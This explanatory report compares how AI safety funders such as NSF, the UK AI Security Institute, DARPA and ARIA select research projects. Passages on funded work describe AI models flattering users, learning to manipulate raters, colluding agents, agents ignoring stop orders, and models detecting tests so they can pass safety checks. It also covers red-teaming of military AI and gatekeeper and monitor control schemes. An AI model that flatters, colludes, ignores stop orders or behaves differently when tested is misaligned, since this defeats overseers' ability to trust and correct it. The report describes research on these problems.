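The complaint is a fair description of the winners, but it is not evidence that NSF chose badly, because the program largely funded the kind of research its call described. A funder that mainly wants work on language models would need to name them in the call, find reviewers who study them, and accept weaker definitions of safety than a drone engineer can offer.

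### The UK competition

The AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) systemic safety grants were smaller, shorter and open to a wider range of people. Its *Systemic Safety Grants* call offered about 20 exploratory grants of up to £200,000 over 12 months. Researchers from universities, companies and civil society could apply from any field and at any career stage, as long as a UK organisation held the grant. AISI hoped the call would also reach groups it had overlooked or underestimated.

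The UK grants were about as large per year as NSF's. An award of £200,000 is worth roughly $270,000, and NSF's first-round average of $990,000 is $250,000 to $330,000 a year if spread over three or four years. But the British teams had much less time. A university that needs several months to hire a researcher would use up much of a 12-month grant period before the work properly began.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. EPSRC and Innovate UK led the evaluation, in which more than 150 external reviewers produced a shortlist of 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed those applications for merit and potential impact. AISI made the final selection of 20.

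| Stage | Applications considered | Applications that went through | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review | over 300 | 82 | at most 27% |
| Expert panel and AISI's final choice | 82 | 20 | 24% |
| Whole competition | over 300 | 20 | at most 7% |

The last row of the table is the award rate, the number of projects funded divided by the number of applications. It is a weak measure of the quality of the rejected applications, because AISI had planned about 20 grants before it saw any proposals. Twice as many applications would have halved the rate even if every proposal had been excellent.

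A low award rate wastes researchers' time. If each initial application took one week, 300 applicants together spent about six working years applying, and more than 90 percent of that time went into applications that weren't funded. AISI and its partners reduced the work by asking only shortlisted teams for a detailed budget, while NSF's single stage required full paperwork from everyone.

The panel and AISI both influenced the final cut from 82 to 20, but AISI announced only the combined result. If the panel recommended 20 projects and AISI accepted them all, the experts effectively chose the winners, but if the panel recommended 50, AISI had wide discretion. Publishing the number of recommended projects would show how much discretion AISI had without embarrassing any applicant.

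A specialist funder that makes the final decision can balance the list of grants, for instance by dropping the third proposal on deepfakes in favour of the only one on hospitals. It can also favour its own ideas about which risks matter. NSF's arrangement with Open Philanthropy guarded against that bias but left the specialist unable to correct an unbalanced list.

Universities led 17 of the 20 winning British projects, including three led by Oxford, whose machine-learning groups are well known. The three projects not led by universities went to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; Newton's Tree, a small health technology company; and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A conventional computer science call might miss applicants like the last two.

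The two programs also treated partners differently. NSF barred applications involving its partners' employees. The UK government named the Turing Institute as a partner when it announced its grants in May 2024, though the later call listed only EPSRC and Innovate UK, and the institute went on to win an award. Outside reviewers and a panel assessed its application, and nothing suggests that it received special treatment, but a rule like NSF's would have prevented any question of favoritism.

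### What "systemic" included and left out

The AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguished work on AI models from work on the society that uses them. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the difference with misinformation. Training a model to make fewer factual errors was out of scope because it would change the model, but helping people to trust legitimate digital content, even when AI output is often unreliable, was in scope. AISI was mainly interested in problems likely to arise within two to five years, and less so in highly advanced AI that might take much longer to arrive.

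Three of the winning projects show how much room this left:

- The Alan Turing Institute studied how AI-generated disinformation could lead to public disorder after a security incident. A false video might spread in the hours after an attack, for example, before the police have confirmed any facts.
- Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham worked on processes for investigating AI incidents and learning from them. Aviation has investigators who publish the causes of crashes so that every airline can respond.
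- Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford examined how AI should handle hard choices. Some options, such as two very different careers, may be neither better nor worse than each other nor exactly equal. Chang, a philosopher, calls such options "on a par". An AI system that gives each option a single score cannot represent this.

The Turing and Nottingham projects easily fit AISI's definition because they concern the public, the police and the institutions that learn from accidents. The Oxford project fits less well because it concerns how an AI system makes its decisions. Another Oxford award covered the testing and certification of AI agents that operate a computer. Either the call's boundary was looser in practice than the misinformation example suggested, or reviewers decided that a good project near the edge was worth funding.

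Six of the 20 project titles mention agents, so the topic was popular with the reviewers, the applicants or both. Several of these projects study how agents interact, including whether they might start to collude without being designed to. This question is systemic in a stricter sense, because testing a single agent would miss the problem.

The systemic safety grants excluded work on models, which ruled out most interpretability and alignment research. AISI later funded such research through the Alignment Project. For the systemic safety grants, AISI had explicitly invited proposals on topics such as insurance against AI risks and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, but none of the 20 titles mentions insurance or biosecurity. An open call may not attract a fundable proposal on every topic it names, so a funder that considers a gap serious may have to approach researchers itself.

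## Selection by staff who help shape the proposals: the UK Challenge Fund and Alignment Project

Outsiders did most of the reviewing for AISI's systemic safety grants. AISI's own researchers play a larger part in the two funds that followed, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. Applicants to both start with a short expression of interest, which AISI uses to decide who may submit a full proposal. AISI then assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helps improve the proposal before the final decision.

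### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 for research on AI security. The AI Security Institute wanted work on cyberattacks and other misuse, attempts to get past AI models' safeguards, and AI failures in systems such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, but companies could not apply.

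AISI asked for research that would not happen without the grant. The condition is sensible, but almost any applicant can claim to meet it, and reviewers have little evidence to check the claim against.

AISI assessed applications as they came in instead of comparing them all after a deadline. Applicants did not have to wait for others to apply, but reviewers had to judge each proposal without knowing what would arrive later. If they set the standard too low, the money could run out before the best proposals came, and if they set it too high, some would go unspent.

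More than a hundred applications arrived in the first three months, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Potential applicants had also told AISI how the program could be clearer, faster and more accessible, and it made four changes:

- It began paying grantees monthly instead of at the end of the project.
- It revised its list of priority topics to match its own research agenda.
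- It published guidance on costs, because budgets had confused many applicants.
- It added a second webinar, where its research teams would explain what they wanted to fund.

The old payment rule probably discouraged some small organisations from applying. A small nonprofit with a £200,000 grant would have had to pay its staff out of savings until the project ended, while a large university could easily have covered those wages.

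AISI named the winners of its systemic safety grants and of the Alignment Project, but it appears not to have published a list of Challenge Fund awards. Without one, outsiders cannot calculate the award rate or tell whether AISI spent the whole £5 million.

### The first application to the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project used the same method on a larger scale, with a fixed deadline in September 2025. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. Independent researchers could too, usually with a host organisation to manage the grant. Companies might receive venture capital instead of a grant.

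The expression of interest allowed up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on what the project would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. The total limit was 1,200 words, compared with NSF's 15 pages. Applicants also listed their collaborators and five relevant pieces of earlier work, and linked to a career profile such as a Google Scholar page.

The AI Security Institute told applicants that a successful proposal had to pass all five of its criteria. Suppose a statistician wanted to measure how often an AI agent ignores an order to stop, which might happen once in several million tasks. The criteria would apply as follows:

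- Relevance: the research must help prevent dangerous actions by AI systems, or help design systems that do not attempt them. An agent that ignores a stop order fits easily.
- Feasibility: the plan must suit the time and budget. The statistician could not promise to run several billion tasks on a £100,000 grant.
- Innovation: the project must go beyond a small improvement to existing work. Running a standard test on a newer model would probably fail.
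- Actionability: the project needs clear outputs and a route to their use, such as software that a developer could run before releasing an agent.
- Team: the applicants need the right skills and record, and a reasonable budget. The statistician might have to recruit somebody who has built AI agents.

The fourth criterion is awkward for pure theory, because a theorem about idealised learning systems may be original and important yet have no practical use for ten years. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick results and distant ones, so theorists could still pass by explaining how their result might eventually make AI safer, which funders call a theory of change. Only shortlisted applicants got help with this explanation.

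### What research sponsors do

AISI chose each sponsor to suit the proposal's subject. Over three or four weeks, the sponsor could advise on the project's scope, methods, risks and budget, then check the proposal before the applicant submitted it. For example, a sponsor might notice that an economist had assumed an AI system cannot copy itself, and suggest a model without that assumption.

Sponsors also carried out the first quality review of the expressions of interest, so the same group of experts helped to pick the shortlist and improve the proposals. They may also help to monitor the funded projects, typically through monthly calls.

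A panel that excluded the sponsors reviewed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a selection board then made the final decision. AISI kept this process separate to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will naturally want it to win. Sponsors also could not tell applicants the result.

This separation let the panel turn down a proposal that a sponsor had overrated, but the panel could not correct a mistaken rejection in the first round because it never saw the proposals that sponsors had rejected. NSF's outside experts, by contrast, read every complete proposal.

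Sponsors could also steer research toward AISI's ideas. An applicant with three weeks left and £500,000 at stake has little reason to argue with the expert assigned to help. AISI gave applicants an email address for concerns about their sponsor, though few would want to complain during a competition. Comparing a sample of first applications with the final proposals would show how much the sponsors had changed the proposals and whether the projects had become more alike.

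### The odds at each stage

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

| Stage | Applications considered | Applications that went through | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | over 800 | 101 | about 13% |
| Full proposal | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Whole competition | over 800 | 60 | about 7.5% |

The Alignment Project had an overall award rate close to that of the systemic safety grants, but it made more of its cuts early. It rejected about 700 of its 740 unsuccessful applicants, or 94 percent, at the first stage, compared with 78 percent for the systemic safety grants.

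Early rejection saves applicants a lot of work. If an expression of interest takes three working days and a full proposal another 15, the applicants together spent about 3,900 days, compared with 12,000 if all 800 had written full proposals. The true saving is smaller because a short form attracts people who would never have written a full proposal. AISI also let researchers submit several different ideas at once, which NSF had not allowed.

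The drawback of this method is that nearly everything depends on a quick first reading. The AI Security Institute planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. At half an hour per application, 800 applications take 400 hours, or a full week's work for ten people. Reviewers could read early applications before the deadline, and the work may have taken longer than planned, but they can't have spent long on each one.

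If 150 of the 800 ideas were excellent and the first readers recognised two-thirds of them, they would have rejected 50 excellent ideas that no later stage could recover. AISI could estimate how many it actually lost by asking a second group of reviewers to read a random sample of the rejected applications. If the second group would have shortlisted many of them, the first reading was too hasty or the reviewers' tastes differed too much.

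Rejected applicants received no individual feedback. They could revise and resubmit in a later round, but they would have had to guess what to change. Writing full comments for 700 people would have taken weeks, but telling each of them which of the five criteria they had failed would have taken very little time and spared future reviewers some resubmissions that had no chance.

The 59 percent success rate at the second stage was partly due to money that arrived late. At the average award of about £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for around 33 projects, a third of the shortlist. The £12 million announced in February 2026 paid for roughly 27 more. A funder copying this design should not promise shortlisted applicants a better-than-even chance unless it already has the money.

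### What the Alignment Project funded

AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range of its awards. One comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* explains the reasoning behind it. Language models learn by imitating human writing and may pick up human drives from it. Training on human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them, so a model can learn to influence people instead of informing them.

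Scientist AI is meant to make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. It tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. For example, it could treat "the moon landing was faked" as a claim from a particular website rather than a fact. One component proposes hypotheses in ordinary language and another checks them, so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of hidden goals or deception.

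The second project comes from the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. They use mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that self-interested people behave well. An auctioneer, for instance, can choose rules under which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The project looks for similar rules for AI systems. Part of it models how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. An assistant might learn that its user enjoys praise and start praising bad work.

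The economists' project also concerns memory. A human negotiator who has seen the other side's highest price cannot forget it. Engineers could build an AI negotiator that uses that price to check whether a deal is possible and then erases it, which would make some agreements safer for both sides.

The third project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. The possible settings of those numbers are like a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. An ordinary optimiser is like a ball that friction brings to rest in a valley, and engineers find it hard to predict which one. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, is more like a ball without friction, so it keeps moving, and a known probability distribution describes where it is likely to be.

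The Stanford team will test this method on larger models and examine whether engineers can use its predictability to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. For example, flattering users may be a simpler solution than giving them correct answers, so an ordinary optimiser could produce a model that flatters.

Anyone assessing the fund should count fields, countries and organisations from AISI's full list of winners. A smaller group of 11 projects gives a rough picture of who won. It consists of AISI's three examples, the four Canadian grants and four awards that the winners' own institutions announced:

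| Main field | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and learning theory | 4 | rare failures, corrective training, human preferences, how misalignment arises |
| Economics and game theory | 3 | rules and incentives, trust between people and AI, groups of AI agents |
| Physics | 2 | optimisers, artificial data for studying how models learn |
| Machine learning | 2 | Scientist AI, models that detect tests |

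Universities lead nine of the 11, and LawZero and a German research institute lead the other two. Five are in Canada, four are in the United States, one is in Germany, and one is split between France and the United States. None is British, but this is weak evidence about the fund, because the group includes only awards that were publicised, and Canada announced all of its own.

Two of the statistics projects come from Stanford, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. In one, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous misaligned system. John Duchi leads the other, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

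According to the UK government, institutions in 42 countries applied, but the winning projects came from only eight. Chance, rather than favouritism toward rich countries, could explain much of this gap. At an award rate of 7.5 percent, a country with five applications has about a two-in-three chance of winning nothing. The number of applications from each country would show whether any did much worse than chance would predict.

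### Newcomers or established safety teams

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to attract researchers from outside AI safety. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, it deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, including economics. The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* argues that treating AI agents as strategic players could help alignment methods keep working as the agents become more capable.

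Economists have long experience with this kind of problem. If a bank pays its staff for each account they open, they may open accounts nobody asked for. A good contract has to work even after the staff have spotted every loophole, and a good method for training an AI system has to meet the same standard. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced another award in this area, to Smolin and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University, for work on misalignment and trust between people and AI.

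In an even clearer example, from statistics, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will apply standard methods for rare events to language models, where researchers have made little use of them, according to Brooks. If a model passes a number of random tests without failing, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about three divided by that number. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10 million requests would therefore take around 30 million tests. Researchers in other fields have faced this problem for decades. To estimate the chance that a flood will overtop a dam, for example, engineers can simulate many severe storms and then correct for how rare such storms are.

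The argument for funding established teams is that they can start at once. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany (2026) announced a two-year grant to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, who already lead groups working on AI safety. The grant will pay for five full-time researchers to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every safety check and still be dangerous. The team plans to open-source its tools for measuring the problem and its methods for reducing it.

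A newcomer might spend six months, a quarter of even a two-year project, learning what alignment researchers have already tried. Newcomers may also keep working on the problem they already wanted to study, as critics might say of NSF's control theorists. Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto will use simulated particle-physics data, whose true structure is known, to study how AI models learn and how they improve with scale. The results could help researchers understand any model, but their connection to alignment is indirect.

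Some of this research could also make AI more capable. The Stanford optimiser project will test whether a change to one part of the model speeds up training and improves performance, which AI companies would want for commercial reasons. NSF refused projects that improved safety mainly as a side effect of better performance. The Stanford project might still have met NSF's rule, because its main aim is predictability. AISI's five criteria did not require reviewers to consider the question.

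Research sponsors can help make up for newcomers' lack of experience by pointing out earlier work and keeping an economist, for example, from working on a problem that real AI systems don't have. But sponsors start helping only after the first stage has removed 87 percent of applicants. Until then, the economist has to persuade an alignment specialist in 500 words, while an established team already knows what the specialist is looking for. A short consultation before the first deadline would help newcomers more than a month of coaching after it.

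The fund mostly gave experienced researchers a reason to work on alignment. Bergemann and Morris, for example, both hold named professorships. AISI told people changing careers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful work in the field, so a talented beginner would usually have needed to join somebody else's team.

On balance, this fund is better spent on newcomers. An established safety team will study safety anyway and can approach donors such as Coefficient Giving, while a grant may be the only reason an economist turns to alignment. The argument is weaker if the economist drops the subject when the money runs out. Some problems also need specialists now, such as test awareness, which can undermine the safety tests that other researchers rely on.

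### Company money and the choice of projects

OpenAI and the other technology companies that support the Alignment Project have a commercial interest in its results. For example, a funded project might show that a safety method one of them advertises does not work.

OpenAI said its grant did not influence selection. This seems to conflict with AISI's guidance, which let each funder score applications by its own criteria and based the final decisions on the reviews.

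Both statements can be true. AISI published the guidance in July 2025, well before OpenAI joined. The guidance allowed funders to score applications but didn't require it. Full proposals were due in October and OpenAI announced its grant the following February, so reviewers had probably done most of their work by then.

OpenAI's statement covers only its own money. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start, but AISI has not explained in its guidance or announcements whether either company scored applications, what criteria it used or how much its scores counted. CIFAR paid for four projects in Canada, which shows that a funder's money can go to its own priorities. A preference for one country is easy to see and defend, but outsiders would find it much harder to detect a company's preference for research that suits its products.

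Companies can give useful advice because their engineers know which methods would work on a large commercial model and which would cost too much to use. But a company could give low scores to research that might embarrass it or help a competitor. AISI could get most of the benefit by asking companies for written comments on feasibility and leaving the scores to the independent panel. NSF was stricter and let its philanthropic partners watch the review but not take part.

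Funders may also have influence after the awards. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should check with the funder before publishing results. A team that expects to find flaws in a company's models needs to know before it applies whether that company can delay the paper. Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and can extend that licence to others, which could include its corporate backers.

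A similar question arises about the fund's advisers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says seven experts guide the project's direction and research focus, including Bengio, LawZero's founder. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onward, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. But AISI has not said whether advisers see or score applications. It could remove the doubt by listing the advisers, reviewers and funders who withdrew from each decision.

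## Selection by a program manager: DARPA and ARIA

AISI's research sponsors can improve a proposal but cannot approve it. A DARPA program manager or an ARIA programme director has much more control, starting with deciding what a field is missing. Applicants compete to carry out part of the official's plan, so they have less freedom than an NSF grantee to pursue their own ideas.

### From an idea to a program

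A DARPA manager has to persuade the agency's leaders before inviting anyone to apply. DARPA assesses every proposed program with eight questions that George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, drew up, according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. AI Quantified (AIQ), a current program on what AI models can do, shows what the answers might look like. A reader can piece most of them together from DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the announcement that opened the program to applicants:

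- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon? Work out in advance what an AI model can and cannot do.
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits? They give the model a test, but its score may not hold for other questions.
- What is new, and why might it succeed? Mathematics that predicts results beyond the test.
- Who cares? The armed forces, which need to know how an AI system will behave before they rely on it.
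- What are the risks? The mathematics may work only for small models or simple tasks.
- How much will it cost? DARPA's announcement gave no total.
- How long will it take? Three years.
- What are the mid-term and final "exams"? An evaluation after 18 months and another at the end, with numerical targets.

Former managers do not treat the questions as a rulebook. Steven Buchsbaum, who worked at DARPA and later helped launch a similar agency for homeland security, called them a "useful conversation starter", according to The Learning Agency. The question about exams still helps anyone who later judges the program, because the manager must choose the test before seeing the results.

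### Choosing the teams

After approval, DARPA publishes a broad agency announcement, which describes a problem and invites different ways of solving it. An ordinary government tender instead specifies what the supplier must deliver. DARPA refuses research that would mainly produce small improvements on existing methods.

DARPA published AIQ's announcement on 4 June 2024. Applicants could attend an information day on 14 June and had to send a two-page abstract by 25 June. DARPA then encouraged or discouraged a full proposal from each team and gave its reasons in writing. Only teams it encouraged could submit a full proposal, which was due by 13 August. AISI did not give written reasons to the 700 people it turned down at the same stage of the Alignment Project.

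DARPA judged full proposals on three criteria, in descending order of importance: scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and realistic costs. It told applicants not to propose low-risk ideas or junior staff just to look cheaper. Reviewers assessed each proposal on its own merits, not against the others. DARPA then chose among the acceptable proposals according to its technical and policy goals and the money available. If the two best proposals relied on the same branch of mathematics, for example, the program manager could recommend only one of them, along with a slightly weaker proposal that tried something else.

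### Why DARPA uses contracts

DARPA offered AIQ teams procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", but no ordinary grants. A cooperative agreement resembles a grant, but the agency takes an active part in the project. An "other transaction" is an agreement exempt from most procurement rules, which can suit companies that rarely work for the government.

The parts of a DARPA program have to fit together. In AIQ, one team's theory is of little use to the program until another team can run it as software and test it. A grantee can often switch to a more interesting problem halfway through, but an AIQ team that did so would leave the testers with nothing to test. DARPA therefore agrees on a schedule of tasks with each team and checks progress through monthly calls, site visits and regular meetings of all the lead researchers. If the program misses its targets, DARPA's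 leaders, many of them former program managers, can change its course or end it.

Close management takes up researchers' time. AIQ applicants had to budget for seven trips over three years and submit a separate volume on costs with a standard spreadsheet. A defence contractor has staff for this, but a mathematics department may not.

### AIQ: predicting what a model can do

People test AI models with quizzes much like those for humans, but a model that answers a question correctly may fail when somebody rewords it. When DARPA (2024) announced AIQ, the program's manager, Patrick Shafto, argued that this problem was mathematical. DARPA's *AIQ* page concludes that only mathematics can guarantee how far a test result will carry over to new cases.

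The program has two technical areas, DARPA's name for the main divisions of the work. Theory teams derive the mathematics and turn it into software. Evaluation teams test their predictions on large models. The theory covers three levels:

- Specific problems: will a model that planned one delivery route correctly also plan a similar one?
- Classes of problems: how well will it do on route planning in general, or on tasks that combine map reading with arithmetic?
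- Choice of design: which kind of model will do best on a whole class of problems, ideally before anyone has trained it?

One of the mathematical tools that DARPA suggested for specific problems is Lipschitz continuity. A function f has this property if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, L, of the change in its input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Suppose f measures the size of a model's error on a question, and L is 2. If the error on a tested question is 0.1 and a new question lies at a distance of 0.05, the new error can be at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2. The guarantee covers every question within that distance, including untested ones. Researchers must still define the distance between two questions and find a small enough L, which is difficult. If a minor rewording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, L is large and the guarantee is almost useless.

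DARPA set a target for specific problems of predicting a model's results to within 5 percent of the true value. Testers hide some of the results, and the theory team predicts them from the rest. If the model scores 80 on the hidden questions, a prediction between 76 and 84 meets the target.

The target, a prediction within 5 percent of the true value, is useful because it is clear whether a team has met it, but it is a weak test of safety when failures are rare. Suppose a navigation model is right 95 percent of the time and a theory team predicts 99.7 percent. The prediction meets the target, yet a commander relying on it would face 5 errors per hundred answers instead of 0.3, almost 17 times as many as expected. A target based on the error rate would have been much harder to meet, and more useful. A team could also meet the 5 percent target by fitting a curve to past results, which would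 produce a good forecast but no guarantee, so an assessor should look at the theorems as well as the scores.

DARPA barred any organisation from working in both technical areas, so no theory team can evaluate its own work. Kitware, a software company, received a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building MAGNET, a system that checks the theorists' predictions on large datasets and generates unusually difficult questions. A government team works with the evaluators on the tests.

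In mid-2024, the announcement named the models for evaluation, including Llama and Phi-2, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2023. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) reports that SRI International, a research institute in California, received an AIQ award on 15 May 2025. A full 36 months would take its work to May 2028, when a theory that held only for Phi-2 would be of little interest. Kitware plans to use current, full-scale models, which reduces the problem.

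### SABER and CLARA

SABER, which DARPA opened to applicants in March 2025, deals with the security of military AI on the ground and in the air. Researchers have found many ways to attack AI models, but they usually test these attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings. DARPA concluded that the risks to AI systems on a real battlefield were largely unknown. SABER aims to create an exemplary "red team", a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

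According to DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's program manager and a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, said that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy might combine different attacks to cause real harm. This is a good reason for central design, because a university group with an ordinary grant could study one kind of attack but would be unlikely to have access to military vehicles or a team of specialists in the other kinds.

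DARPA divided the program among groups that depend on one another. For example, some groups form the red team, and another gives the red team details of the vehicles and drones it will test. Applicants had eight weeks to apply, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). They found the division of work hard to follow. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) answers more than 80 of their questions, including several about which group supplies what.

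A newer program, CLARA, aims to build AI that is designed to be easier to check. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software applies explicit rules one step at a time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that DARPA expects open-source software from the teams. In a medical system, for instance, a learned model might recognise symptoms in a patient's notes, and written rules might then determine the treatment. A doctor could read the rules and see which one the system had used. The learned model could still misread the notes, so CLARA does not remove the need for work like AIQ.

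### Safeguarded AI and its gatekeeper

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the closest civilian counterpart to these programs. In its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, David Dalrymple (2024) argued that existing safety tests could reveal a problem but provided little confidence that none remained. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome would not exceed some limit for any starting condition in a defined set of plausible ones.

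The proposed solution was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only after checking a proof that it will stay within agreed limits. Imagine an AI system that balances a country's electricity supply. The gatekeeper would need:

- A world model: a mathematical description of the power stations, cables, weather and demand, including what the engineers are unsure about.
- A safety specification: a precise statement of what must not happen, such as a blackout, and how unlikely it has to be.
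- A proof and a checker: an argument that the AI system meets the specification in that world model, and a small, reliable program that confirms each step.

One kind of proof uses a barrier certificate, a formula that assigns a number to every possible state of the grid. The number must be zero or less in every permitted starting state and above zero in every blackout state, and it must never rise while the AI system is in control. If all three conditions hold, a grid that starts in a permitted state can never reach a blackout. For storms and other chance events, related methods put an upper limit on the probability of a blackout instead. Finding the formula may take an enormous search, but checking it is much easier. An untrusted AI model can do the search because a sound checker will reject any false proof.

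The safety specification needs as much care as the proof. Dalrymple gave an example in which the AI system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This sensibly excludes harm that would have happened anyway. But if a storm was going to cut off a hospital, a controller that made no attempt to help would still meet the specification, so the engineers would need a separate requirement for how well the system does its job.

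The main objection to the approach is that a proof covers only the world model, which may omit something important about the world. If the engineers forgot to include that power lines sag in a heatwave, the power could still fail despite a flawless proof. Dalrymple's answer was to have teams of people audit the models. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann also wants monitors that compare the running system with the model and report mismatches. These would help, but a monitor may not detect the omission until the lines are already sagging. The approach is therefore most convincing where people can describe the system's surroundings almost completely, as with software.

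### How ARIA divided the work

The original plan had three technical areas, each intended to disprove a common objection. ARIA later changed all three:

| Original area | Objection | ARIA's decision by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools | Nobody can define safety mathematically for real systems | Expanded |
| 2. Machine learning | AI that provably meets such a definition could not compete | Cancelled |
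| 3. Applications | Nobody would use it | Redirected to cybersecurity and renumbered as area 2 |

ARIA chose 22 projects to work on the theory behind the tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded teams, they share the task of producing one document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Most project leaders work at universities, but two are independent researchers. Separate calls covered the software, how people would use it, and its effects on society. The call for software and user interfaces offered £14.2 million to three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

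Dalrymple had planned to choose the application teams last. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, ARIA moved the call for these teams forward so that future users could say what they needed from the tools. It chose nine teams, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains.

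The program's largest single planned investment was in the machine-learning area, where ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the program's budget, to one organisation. The organisation would have to show that it could do the research and that its governance would keep its decisions in line with the public interest. Up to five teams received funding to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

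### Why ARIA changed the plan

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in late 2025, shortly before proposals were due. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview with Dalrymple, describes the decision. Dalrymple had told two colleagues that the competition would probably end without a winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive in a call soon afterwards.

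The main reason was that commercial AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. Four or five leading models in a row had exceeded the forecast. A specialist team might have spent £18 million on abilities that ordinary models would soon have anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools, which both people and AI models could use.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications area, which would have funded uses in fields such as energy grids and supply chains. The nine existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few of them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page, the area had rested partly on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but developers had since done so. Cybersecurity had become more urgent because attackers could now use powerful AI too.

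The revised thesis adds a political reason. Dalrymple had hoped that leading powers would agree to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. In a simplified model, such an agreement was possible if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. Ammann judged that an agreement was now less likely to come in time, so the program now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

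Ammann, who had helped to run the program since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as programme director in 2026, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents this as a normal result of fixed terms. Directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and Dalrymple had served almost three. ARIA had already cancelled the machine-learning award, so the new director did not cause that change of plan.

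ARIA's reasoning about commercial progress looks sound. By 2026 it could cite a test in which ordinary AI models wrote programs that met 82 percent of the formal specifications in one programming language, though only 27 percent in another. But the £18 million was also meant to support a nonprofit with strong governance. Better models from AI companies do not replace such a nonprofit, and ARIA says much less about this in its explanations.

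The new plan also shifts the program from making an AI system itself safe, as the gatekeeper was meant to do, to using AI to make other software safe. The cybersecurity projects protect people against the misuse of AI but do little to control an AI system with unintended goals, so most of the £59 million should no longer count as public spending on alignment.

### The cybersecurity competition

On 20 May 2026, ARIA opened a £20 million call offering three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important security software and prove that it works as specified. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call explains why this needs AI. Verifying seL4, a small but critical part of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day. At that speed, engineers could never verify most of the software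 a power company uses.

Applicants submitted proposals of up to five pages. Experts inside and outside ARIA reviewed them, but the programme director leads the selection and has to justify the choices internally. The director can also choose projects for how well they fit together. ARIA expects proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others, whereas AISI's Alignment Project required a pass on all five of its own. In later rounds, ARIA may decline to fund anyone, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

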